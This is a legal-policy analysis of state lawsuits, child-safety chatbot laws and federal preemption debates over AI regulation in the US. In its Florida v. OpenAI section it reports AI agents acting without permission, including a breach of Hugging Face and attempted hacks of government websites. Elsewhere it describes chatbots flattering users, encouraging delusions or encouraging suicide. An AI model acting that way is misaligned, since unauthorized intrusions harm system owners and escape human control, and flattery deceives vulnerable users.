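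California's experience in 2025 fit the prediction that child-safety laws must lose their audits to pass, but that prediction no longer holds. This doesn't mean that California will extend its audits to adults' products or to risks unrelated to children. The first evidence of that would be a bill requiring such audits, and the legislature considered something close to that in SB 813 and declined to pass it.

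### New York and the other states

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that New York's S 9051 had recently passed and that it builds on the language of AB 1064, which Newsom had rejected. Two California groups, Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, said they would support SB 1119 if it incorporated parts of the New York bill. The committee suggested aligning the two bills to meet requests for a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. California later added its provisions on romance and emotional reliance to the final text.

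Language from a vetoed California bill influenced a New York bill, which California advocates then used to argue for a stricter law at home. Such copying is common among child-safety bills, and it shows that states learn from one another about chatbots and children. It does not show that they go on to regulate AI models in general.

Other states have copied Oregon's narrower approach. The six bills modeled on its law would shield AI companies from some liability, while SB 1119 adds liability and states that other legal duties still apply. Padilla hopes SB 1119 will become a "national blueprint", but a legislature that wants to regulate chatbots without fighting the industry would find the Oregon model easier to copy. Nevada's and Illinois's 2025 laws on AI therapy are narrower still because they cover a single use.

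NetChoice has so far focused on social media, and its listed cases do not appear to include a challenge to a chatbot law. The closest challenge is xAI's suit over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which concerns images.

SB 1119's timetable may explain part of the delay in challenging it. Its age rules should take effect in January 2027 and its main duties in July, and companies often sue shortly before a law applies to them, as NetChoice did in Ohio. A company that plans to challenge SB 1119 may want to sue sooner, since xAI's delay counted against it in Minnesota.

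## Lawsuits by attorneys general and families

Most of SB 1119's duties begin in July 2027, but an attorney general or a family who believes a chatbot has hurt a child can sue now, under laws much older than AI. These suits can impose duties that no legislature has adopted, as well as some that judges have blocked when legislatures tried to impose them.

### How old laws create new duties

Most of these suits combine several kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused an injury. Under product liability law, even a careful manufacturer can be liable if its product's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate. Plaintiffs often prove a design defect by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. Consumer-protection statutes forbid deceptive and unfair business practices, and attorneys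 general can usually enforce them without proving that a practice injured a particular person. A state can also ask a court to end a public nuisance, a condition that harms the community.

None of these laws mentions age checks or safety tests. A jury decides afterwards whether a reasonable company would have used them, and other companies then have a reason to adopt them. A judge can also order a defendant to change its product, or the defendant can agree to change it in a settlement.

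NetChoice usually sues before a new statute takes effect, but that does little against suits by attorneys general and families. Negligence law has no effective date, and no court would strike it down on its face, because most negligence has nothing to do with speech. A company also can't sue every parent who might someday bring a case. Once a state has filed an enforcement action in its own courts, federal judges usually decline to interfere. The company therefore has to raise the First Amendment as a defense, often after it has handed over internal documents and with a grieving family in the courtroom. NetChoice was able to challenge Arkansas's Act 901 in advance because the legislature had created a new form of liability by statute. A company could challenge the right to sue under SB 1119 in the same way.

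### Garcia, Raine and the suits that followed

The product liability part of Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* is less well known than the speech question it left open, but it has been more useful to other families. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed where they concerned the design of the Character.AI app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google had contributed the technology behind the app's model. That matters for general AI regulation because it could make a model's supplier liable for an app that another company built with the model. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

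Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025. They asked for damages and an order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, offer parental controls, make ChatGPT refuse to discuss methods of suicide, and undergo regular audits by an independent monitor. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to release it ahead of a Google product. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Much of the case therefore depends on whether ChatGPT caused his death. Families will often find causation hard to prove when a teenager was already suicidal.

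The allegation about testing concerns a model that OpenAI released to everyone, so a jury that accepted it would be judging how a developer prepares a general-purpose model. The order the parents want, though, is mostly about children and self-harm. The legal theories can also easily be used in cases about adults, without any legislature having to extend a children's law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) counted six suits by families of teenagers that October. The next month, plaintiffs filed seven more against OpenAI, most of them about adults.

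### The social media trials

Juries first considered these theories in social media cases in early 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. The same week, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer-protection law by misleading the public about children's safety, and imposed $375 million in penalties. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles.

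The states' trial against Meta opened in federal court in Oakland in August and ended within about a week, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The judge still had to approve the agreement, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that unlikely or impossible, but even a small chance of having to pay a fraction of that sum would be a strong reason to settle.

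Meta agreed to much of what courts had stopped states from requiring by statute.

| What Meta agreed to | Closest statutory rule | What courts did with the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day for children on Instagram and Facebook combined | Virginia's limit of one hour a day per service | Blocked in February 2026 |
| No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | The same hours in California's SB 976 | Blocked in 2024 |
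| Limits on "like" counts | Hidden counts for minors in SB 976 | Ordered blocked in 2025 |
| An independent auditor of its safety features | Risk assessments in California's Design Code | Blocked since 2023 |

The changes go further than most statutes. The Georgia Consumer Protection Division (2026) lists a block on children's access from midnight to 6 a.m. and forced pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of use. The Illinois Attorney General called the changes more comprehensive than any a court had ordered before.

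Meta could waive its own First Amendment objections, but a settlement binds only the company that signs it, so the states tried to use payment terms to influence other companies. MLex (2026) puts Meta's guaranteed payments at $12.1 billion or more over ten years, with about $5 billion more depending on other companies. According to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, the states would receive that additional money only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar features and together paid a matching sum. If YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat all accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit will also fall to one hour on each platform. A similar agreement with one large AI developer could put pressure on the others without a vote in any legislature.

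### What 42 attorneys general asked for

In a December 2025 letter, forty-two attorneys general warned OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and other AI companies that their chatbots might already violate state law by flattering users or encouraging their delusions. They asked the companies for commitments by January 16, 2026.

Some of the requests concerned children, mainly that companies prevent chatbots from giving illegal or inappropriate replies to accounts registered to minors. Most were not limited to children, including the requests for testing before release, recall procedures and outside audits. The attorneys general wanted auditors to be able to publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked companies to notify users who had received harmful replies, much as companies notify customers of a data breach.

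A recall or a test before release affects the model everyone uses, so these requests come closer to general AI regulation than most child-safety statutes do. The requests have no legal force, and Meta's settlement suggests that states get such terms only when a company faces a costly trial. The attorneys general made these requests at the same time as the child-specific ones, not as an extension of them, because the deaths and delusions that worried the attorneys general involved adults as well as teenagers.

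### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's suit links harm to children with the dangers of advanced AI more closely than any other. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed it against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges in ten counts that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted minors while OpenAI advertised it as safe for teenagers. Florida says tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. Each willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, so a court that counted one violation per child could impose hundreds of millions of dollars in penalties.

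Florida's argument about defective design already extended beyond harm to children. The state claims that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. Those dangers include human extinction, which Altman has warned about, and what Florida calls more immediate harms, such as self-harm and teenagers' addiction. As a safer alternative design, Florida suggests that OpenAI could have followed its scientists' advice on testing and kept the safety research teams it dissolved. If a jury accepted that argument, a developer's decision to close a research team could become evidence that its product is defective.

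The complaint sought damages, penalties, an end to the alleged nuisance, a requirement that OpenAI get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and an order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It did not ask the court to control the development of new models.

OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that Florida had raised a federal question by citing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent for data collected from children under 13. Florida had prepared for this by disclaiming every federal claim and citing the Act only as a standard of fairness under state law. The federal court found that it lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit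 Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Other states could draft their complaints the same way to keep their suits in state court.

On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, the state's term for a preliminary injunction. Stan (2026) reports the requests below in *Stop calling it safe*, sorted here by whom they would affect.

| What Florida wants OpenAI to do | Whom it would affect | In the June complaint? |
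|---|---|---|
| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Children, and adults who must prove their age | No |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent | Children | Yes |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy | All users | Yes, as to its risks |
| Stop using first-person language and other human-like features | Apparently all users | Only in general terms |
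| Stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Apparently all users | Only in general terms |
| Build no new models without independent guardrails | Everyone, including people who never use ChatGPT | No |

Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls the last item a demand for "third-party guardrails". Florida's evidence for this demand has little to do with children. The state cites incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents acted without permission, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and access to an Australian health department site. It also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world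 harm.

Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders invited the order by calling for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Florida can treat the pause as an admission, while OpenAI can use it to argue that no order is needed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Walker and Lotz that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that the company wants to work with states on industry-wide rules rather than rules for one company. The Highlands County court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

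The requests about data and advertising are the most likely to succeed, since they follow directly from the consumer-protection claims. The request to keep all minors off ChatGPT goes much further. Florida's HB 3 leaves 16- and 17-year-olds free to use social media, so Attorney General Uthmeier is asking a judge to set a stricter rule for chatbots than legislators set for Instagram. He made a similar request against Snapchat under HB 3, but in August 2025 a federal judge refused to order the company to keep children off its service because the judge thought the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). The Eleventh Circuit's later rulings removed that obstacle for HB 3, but Florida has no equivalent statute to support its request against OpenAI.

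Florida's request about new models is its weakest. A judge would have to connect training outside Florida to an injury inside it, decide what counts as an adequate guardrail, and explain why a suit about deceptive marketing and defective design justifies the order. OpenAI could also object that Florida never asked for this order in its complaint.

Even so, the motion is the clearest attempt yet to turn a child-safety case into control over AI development. It took Uthmeier less than four months. A series of security incidents prompted the new request, and the children's suit was useful mainly because it gave Florida a pending case in which to raise them. Calvert calls the suit a likely "plaintiff's playbook" against chatbot companies. Other attorneys general would probably copy the claims about children and marketing first, because those do not require a judge to supervise a laboratory.

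### Section 230 when the company's own model writes the text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by another "information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a user posts a message urging a teenager to kill himself, the user created it, and the platform is generally immune. If ChatGPT writes the message, OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating it, on the most natural reading of the statute.

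A developer could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote in the training data or what the user typed. That argument has some force when a chatbot quotes a web page, but it is weak when the chatbot writes a new answer to a user's question, since nobody else provided that answer. Character.AI is a somewhat harder case because users create many of its characters. Section 230 might protect the company from liability for a user's description of a character, but the model still writes the character's replies.

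Bloomberg Law reported in October 2025 that no company had yet raised Section 230 in the chatbot cases. One reason may be that Section 230 protects companies only for content someone else provided, while the First Amendment argument treats the output as the developer's own speech. A company that relies on its users' right to receive information avoids some of this conflict, but to use Section 230 it still has to identify someone else who provided the words.

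The statute protects social media companies much more than AI developers. The Los Angeles judge told jurors not to hold Meta and YouTube liable for what other people had posted, so the plaintiff had to blame features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. A family suing an AI developer can base its case on what the chatbot said. Tort law may therefore have more effect on chatbots than on the social networks these theories were first developed against.

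### When the First Amendment limits damages

An award of damages can violate the First Amendment even when a private person brought the suit. The Supreme Court held this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, reasoning that a court uses government power when it enforces state tort law.

Publishers have used the rule to defeat many suits over deaths and injuries. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), the Fifth Circuit threw out a verdict against a magazine whose article on a dangerous sexual practice was found near the body of a fourteen-year-old. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms and needing liver transplants, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Volokh told Bloomberg Law that a jury should not be able to punish a writer for portraying suicide as favorably as *Romeo and Juliet* does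 when almost no one in the audience will imitate it.

Unlike a play, a chatbot replies to one person, sometimes after that person has described a plan to die. Courts have been more willing to allow liability when speech helps a particular person do something dangerous. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for purposes of the case that it had intended to help murderers. *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) involved a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's highest court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, even with words alone, but not for merely encouraging or advising one.

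That distinction is a useful guide to the chatbot cases. Detailed instructions to a teenager who has announced a plan would be hard to defend, but a gloomy conversation about whether life is worth living would probably be protected, if chatbot output is speech at all. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that calling something speech does not mean it can't also be incitement or sexual exploitation.

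Families can avoid part of the First Amendment problem by suing over features the company failed to build, such as an age check or a way to interrupt a conversation about suicide. The court in *Garcia* allowed claims of this kind. After *Chiles*, a complaint about a flattering reply would be harder to recast as a claim about a missing feature.

### Injunctions and prior restraint

Courts are much more suspicious of an order that forbids speech in advance, called a *prior restraint*, than of damages awarded afterwards. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state court had shut down a scandal sheet as a public nuisance, a claim Florida also makes against OpenAI. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that people defamed by a newspaper can sue for damages, but that a state may not silence the paper beforehand except in rare cases, such as the publication of troop movements in wartime.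 Forty years later, the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

This problem is most serious with a temporary injunction, because the judge issues it before a trial on whether the speech is unlawful. The objection is weaker against a narrow order. After a woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep his account suspended for about three weeks (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). That order concerned one identified person and an immediate threat, and it did not dictate what ChatGPT could tell anyone else.

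Florida's requests vary widely by this measure. Misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection, so the court could forbid specific false claims about safety, though a general ban on calling ChatGPT reliable would be too broad. Requiring parental consent for data collection would mostly regulate conduct. A ban on first-person language would control how a chatbot phrases every answer to every user, and it would clearly be a prior restraint if the answers are protected speech. Barring minors from ChatGPT would cut them off from much lawful information before Florida had proved anything.

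Surprisingly, the request to stop building models is less vulnerable to this objection. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution, which had nothing to do with the books. Florida could similarly argue that it wants to stop AI agents from breaking into computers, regardless of what text the models produce. OpenAI would answer that a halt prevents it from creating an expressive product, and a court might agree. But a court would have better grounds for refusing the request in ordinary issues of proof, jurisdiction and the limits of Florida's complaint.

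On November 12, six weeks after Florida's motion, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). Their request is similar to Florida's, but they base it on California's law against unfair business practices and the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, rather than on harm to children.

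The nonprofits' theory supports the order they want better than Florida's does, because the danger they describe comes from development itself. But they have a harder time showing an injury, since California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property, and a risk of future catastrophe is not such a loss. Florida can point to deaths, millions of users and advertisements aimed at parents, and as a state it does not need to show a loss of its own. California's attorney general could also bring the nonprofits' claim without showing a loss.

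## Child-safety exceptions in federal plans to override state AI law

Congress could block many of these state laws and lawsuits with a single statute, because a valid federal law overrides, or *preempts*, conflicting state law. Since 2025, the White House, its allies in Congress and large technology companies have sought a federal law that would preempt state AI rules. Since June 2025, most versions have included some exception for laws that protect children.

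A child-safety exception gives states a reason to present broader rules as child protection. Suppose Congress barred states from requiring audits of AI products but exempted child-safety laws. A state that wanted audits could still require them for every chatbot that children use, which would include most of the popular ones. A company would probably sue, and a judge would have to decide whether the law counted as child safety. That decision would depend on the wording of the exception, which has changed several times.

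### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025, Senate Republicans tried to use a tax and budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, first proposed barring states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund. A later version barred them only from a new $500 million fund (Insurance Journal, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected partly because her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain laws.

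The compromise exempted any "generally applicable law or regulation" and gave examples, including laws on "child online safety" and "child sexual abuse material". But an exempt law also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that this condition would probably defeat the exception. The condition follows a comma at the end of the list, which suggests that it applies to every item. A law aimed at AI imitations burdens AI companies almost exclusively, so the burden is almost by definition disproportionate. The same reasoning would apply to a child-safety law written for chatbots.

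The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the clause more favorably, as adding a few examples to an exemption that already covered consumer protection and tort law. The best argument for that reading is that Congress would probably not have mentioned child online safety if it meant to override most of the laws on the subject. Arnold and Bullock's reading is still more convincing, because the examples illustrate "generally applicable" laws, and a law written for chatbots is not generally applicable.

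Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the clause threatened lawsuits as well as statutes. According to a committee press release, she reasoned that because social media feeds run on automated systems, companies could call liability for an addictive feed an undue burden on AI. She also listed chatbot bills that the moratorium would stop, including a Minnesota proposal to keep minors from using companion chatbots for "recreational purposes".

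Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day after agreeing to it, saying it could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*. On July 1, the Senate voted to remove the moratorium, which had been a top priority for Microsoft and Meta (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025)). Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. One of them, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, celebrated the vote, saying states could now protect children from "completely unregulated AI", according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

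Helping to defeat the moratorium may be the most that concern for children has done for general AI regulation so far. The moratorium targeted state AI laws of almost every kind, and its defeat allowed California and New York to enact frontier AI laws within six months, although neither law is about children. Concern for children was only one of several reasons for opposing the moratorium, along with musicians' rights and states' rights.

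### The executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again later in 2025 to pass it through the annual defense bill, and failed again, as Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* recounts. President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Secretary to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list can lose some broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill, but the bill must not override "otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety.

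This exception is broader than the moratorium's, because it covers laws written specifically for AI and doesn't depend on how much they burden it. But it applies only to the draft bill, and the order's sections on lawsuits and funding contain no exception for child safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration would leave child-safety laws alone, according to Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the order does not keep this promise. That criticism is correct on the text, which leaves the administration free to change the policy Sacks described at any time.

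Child-safety laws that require risk reports are the most exposed to federal override. The Commerce Secretary's list of state laws must include those that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, the same objection that blocked the risk assessments in California's Design Code.

Utah's HB 286 combined frontier AI rules with child protection, as the order's exception seems to encourage states to do, but the White House opposed it. This showed how little the exception could protect a mixed bill. A bill limited to child protection might have fared better.

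### A narrower exception

In March 2026, the White House responded to Trump's request for a bill with a four-page list of recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It recommends that Congress not preempt states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when AI generates the material. Another passage would preserve states' power to enforce general laws against AI developers, "including particular laws to protect children". On the most natural reading, the framework replaces the order's exception for AI laws about children with an exception for ordinary laws that happen to apply to AI.

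The framework would also bar states from regulating AI development. In return, Congress would set requirements for AI services that minors are likely to use. These services would have to adopt age assurance, such as a parent's statement of a child's age, and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The Daily Signal reported that some child-safety advocates wanted more.

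In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft distinguished between developing a model and deploying it. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it could override state laws on frontier developers, but would spare generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after deployment, including companion-chatbot laws.

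California's SB 1119 and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools show how much the wording matters. The table gives the most likely result for each law.

| Federal text | California's SB 1119 | Minnesota's nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium compromise (June 2025) | Overridden, because it applies only to chatbots | Probably overridden, because it targets AI tools |
| Executive order's instructions for a bill (December 2025) | Spared | Spared for images of children, doubtful for images of adults |
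| White House framework (March 2026) | Doubtful, because it is not a general law | Doubtful, because it penalizes companies for images their users make |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Mostly spared, though companies could dispute the assessment before release | Probably spared |

Only under the executive order's wording would a state clearly benefit from calling a law child protection. If Congress used that wording, judges would have to decide how close the connection to children must be. The Supreme Court has struggled with the same phrase in the federal law on employee benefits, which preempts state laws that "relate to" benefit plans. In *New York State Conference of Blue Cross v. Travelers* (1995), it relied on the federal law's purpose rather than a literal reading of those words, because almost everything relates to everything else. A court that did the same here would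 probably exempt SB 1119's limits on how chatbots talk to children, but would be less likely to exempt a required audit of a model's hacking abilities just because teenagers use the model.

An exception for generally applicable laws would instead give states a reason to leave AI out of their statutes, for example by regulating any product that encourages a child to commit suicide. States could also rely on existing consumer-protection law, as attorneys general already do. Preemption with this exception might therefore lead to fewer laws like SB 1119 and more lawsuits like Florida's. The framework would still rule out Florida's request to stop OpenAI from building new models, because granting it would regulate AI development.

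### Trading child safety for preemption

By June 2026, the White House was also negotiating with Blackburn over a package that would preempt some state AI laws. In exchange, the White House would support age verification and two of her bills, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and the NO FAKES Act on unauthorized digital replicas, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The Senate's version of KOSA includes a *duty of care*, which requires platforms to take reasonable steps against certain harms. Blackburn's office said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

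Child-safety exceptions would work against general AI regulation by attracting votes for a federal law that stopped states from regulating AI in other ways. Axios observed in *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) that a serious attempt at preemption would need protections for children to have any chance.

The trade was hard to complete because some of the people it was meant to win over did not want it. Child-safety groups were uneasy about overriding state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how many to override. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that free-speech groups also objected. Cantwell saw no need to tie child safety to "bad AI policy".

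The House passed its own children's package, the KIDS Act. An earlier version would have preempted states' online safety laws for children, but after Democrats objected, the sponsors agreed to set a federal minimum that states could exceed (The Washington Times, 2026). The bill has no duty of care, and its critics in the Senate declared it "dead" there, according to Crowell's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, some covering chatbots (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

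In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In exchange for preemption, its supporters were offering regulation of AI itself, not just protection for children. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year but reported disputes over how far it should go.

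### The GUARD Act

The most developed federal bill on children and chatbots is the *GUARD Act* (S. 3062), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Covington, and sent an amended version to the full Senate in May. As of early December, the Senate does not appear to have voted on it. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

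The committee raised the penalties but narrowed much of the rest.

| Provision | As introduced | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots except those with a narrow purpose | AI companions only |
| What can be a crime | Designing, developing or offering a dangerous chatbot | Offering one to the public |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging or promoting it, whoever the user is | Soliciting, inducing or coercing a minor |
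| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Justice Department regulations | Any that are necessary | None on AI development or operation beyond the bill's own duties |

These changes are strong evidence against the wedge claim at the federal level. The original bill put developers directly at legal risk and gave the Justice Department open-ended power to write rules. A committee that unanimously favored protecting children removed the references to designing and developing chatbots before advancing the bill, and expressly barred the department from using it to regulate AI more widely.

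The amended bill would still affect adults. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Entering a birth date would not be enough. A company could rely on an identity document, a bank's records or a signal from the user's phone that is based on verified identification. The signal under California's AB 1043 probably would not qualify by itself, because it depends on whatever birth date the user or a parent enters.

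Companies would then have to bar all minors from AI companions, even 17-year-olds whose parents approve, whereas SB 1119 lets minors use them with safeguards. The GUARD Act would leave in force any state law that is "at least as protective" of users, so it would not necessarily preempt SB 1119. But it could make much of SB 1119 irrelevant, because California's audits and risk assessments apply to companies that admit children, and a company that had to exclude them from a product would no longer have to audit it.

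General assistants might be an exception, because it is unclear whether the GUARD Act covers them. Its definition of an AI companion includes a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". An assistant that consoles someone about a divorce might fit that definition. Its developer could make it more impersonal to avoid checking everyone's age, and adults would get that version too. Every public chatbot, companion or not, would also have to tell users at the start of each conversation that it is an AI and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

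The free-speech objections mostly concern the age checks and the ban. ITIF criticizes chatbot bills that copy age verification and blanket bans from social media laws, and prefers parental controls. Under *Ashcroft*, the availability of such controls counts against a ban. The ban also covers much conversation that is lawful for minors, whereas *Paxton* concerned material that states may keep from them. The bill also looks content-based, because its definition of a companion depends partly on whether a chatbot's replies suggest affection.

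The bill declares that protecting children from AI companions is a compelling interest. A court would probably accept that, but under *Brown* the government would still have to prove that the ban is necessary.

### Three bills on frontier models

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would regulate the most capable models directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing and would let the government block dangerous models.

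| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

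None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act changed most on this point. The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three, so all of them remain far from passage. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

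If Congress passed one of these bills, states would have no need to present AI rules as child protection, because they could keep regulating frontier developers openly. They would have a reason to do so only if Congress preempted their other laws.

Concern about child safety does not seem to have produced these bills. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials who had dismissed such risks. The administration has since gone further without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. National security concerns thus led federal officials to audits, the duty most often cited as a sign that child-safety law is a route to general AI regulation.

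A few politicians work on both child safety and frontier AI regulation. Schiff is also the lead cosponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act, a chatbot bill that Republican John Curtis introduced in June (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). But Schiff put the two sets of rules in separate bills, which suggests he did not think frontier regulation needed child-safety provisions to pass.

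Some evidence suggests that the two compete for Congress's time. Axios reported in June that the White House's talks with Blackburn made the Obernolte-Trahan draft an unlikely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress. There is stronger evidence that politicians have tried to trade one for the other, because Blackburn's office described the June package on the record. But the trade has not gone through, and the newest frontier bills offer nothing to supporters of preemption.

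### Federal limits that already apply

Even if Congress passes none of these bills, two existing federal rules limit state child-safety laws. One is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which applies to services directed at children and to services whose operators know a user is a child. Florida cites COPPA's rule on parental consent to data collection against OpenAI. COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its rules for the same activities.

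In *Jones v. Google* (2022), the Ninth Circuit read that ban narrowly. Families had sued Google under state law for tracking children on YouTube. Google argued that only COPPA applied, but the court held that a state may provide its own remedy for conduct that COPPA already forbids. A state law that demands more than COPPA is harder to defend. If a state barred chatbots from storing a ten-year-old's conversations even with a parent's consent, a company could argue that COPPA lets parents make that choice. SB 1119 mostly avoids this problem for young children by letting parents change its memory setting.

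COPPA is a minor obstacle to most chatbot laws because it covers only data about children under 13, not flattery, crisis referrals or time limits. The KIDS Act includes parts of COPPA 2.0, a proposal to extend privacy protections to teenagers, so the Act's provision letting states go further could matter more than COPPA's preemption clause does now.

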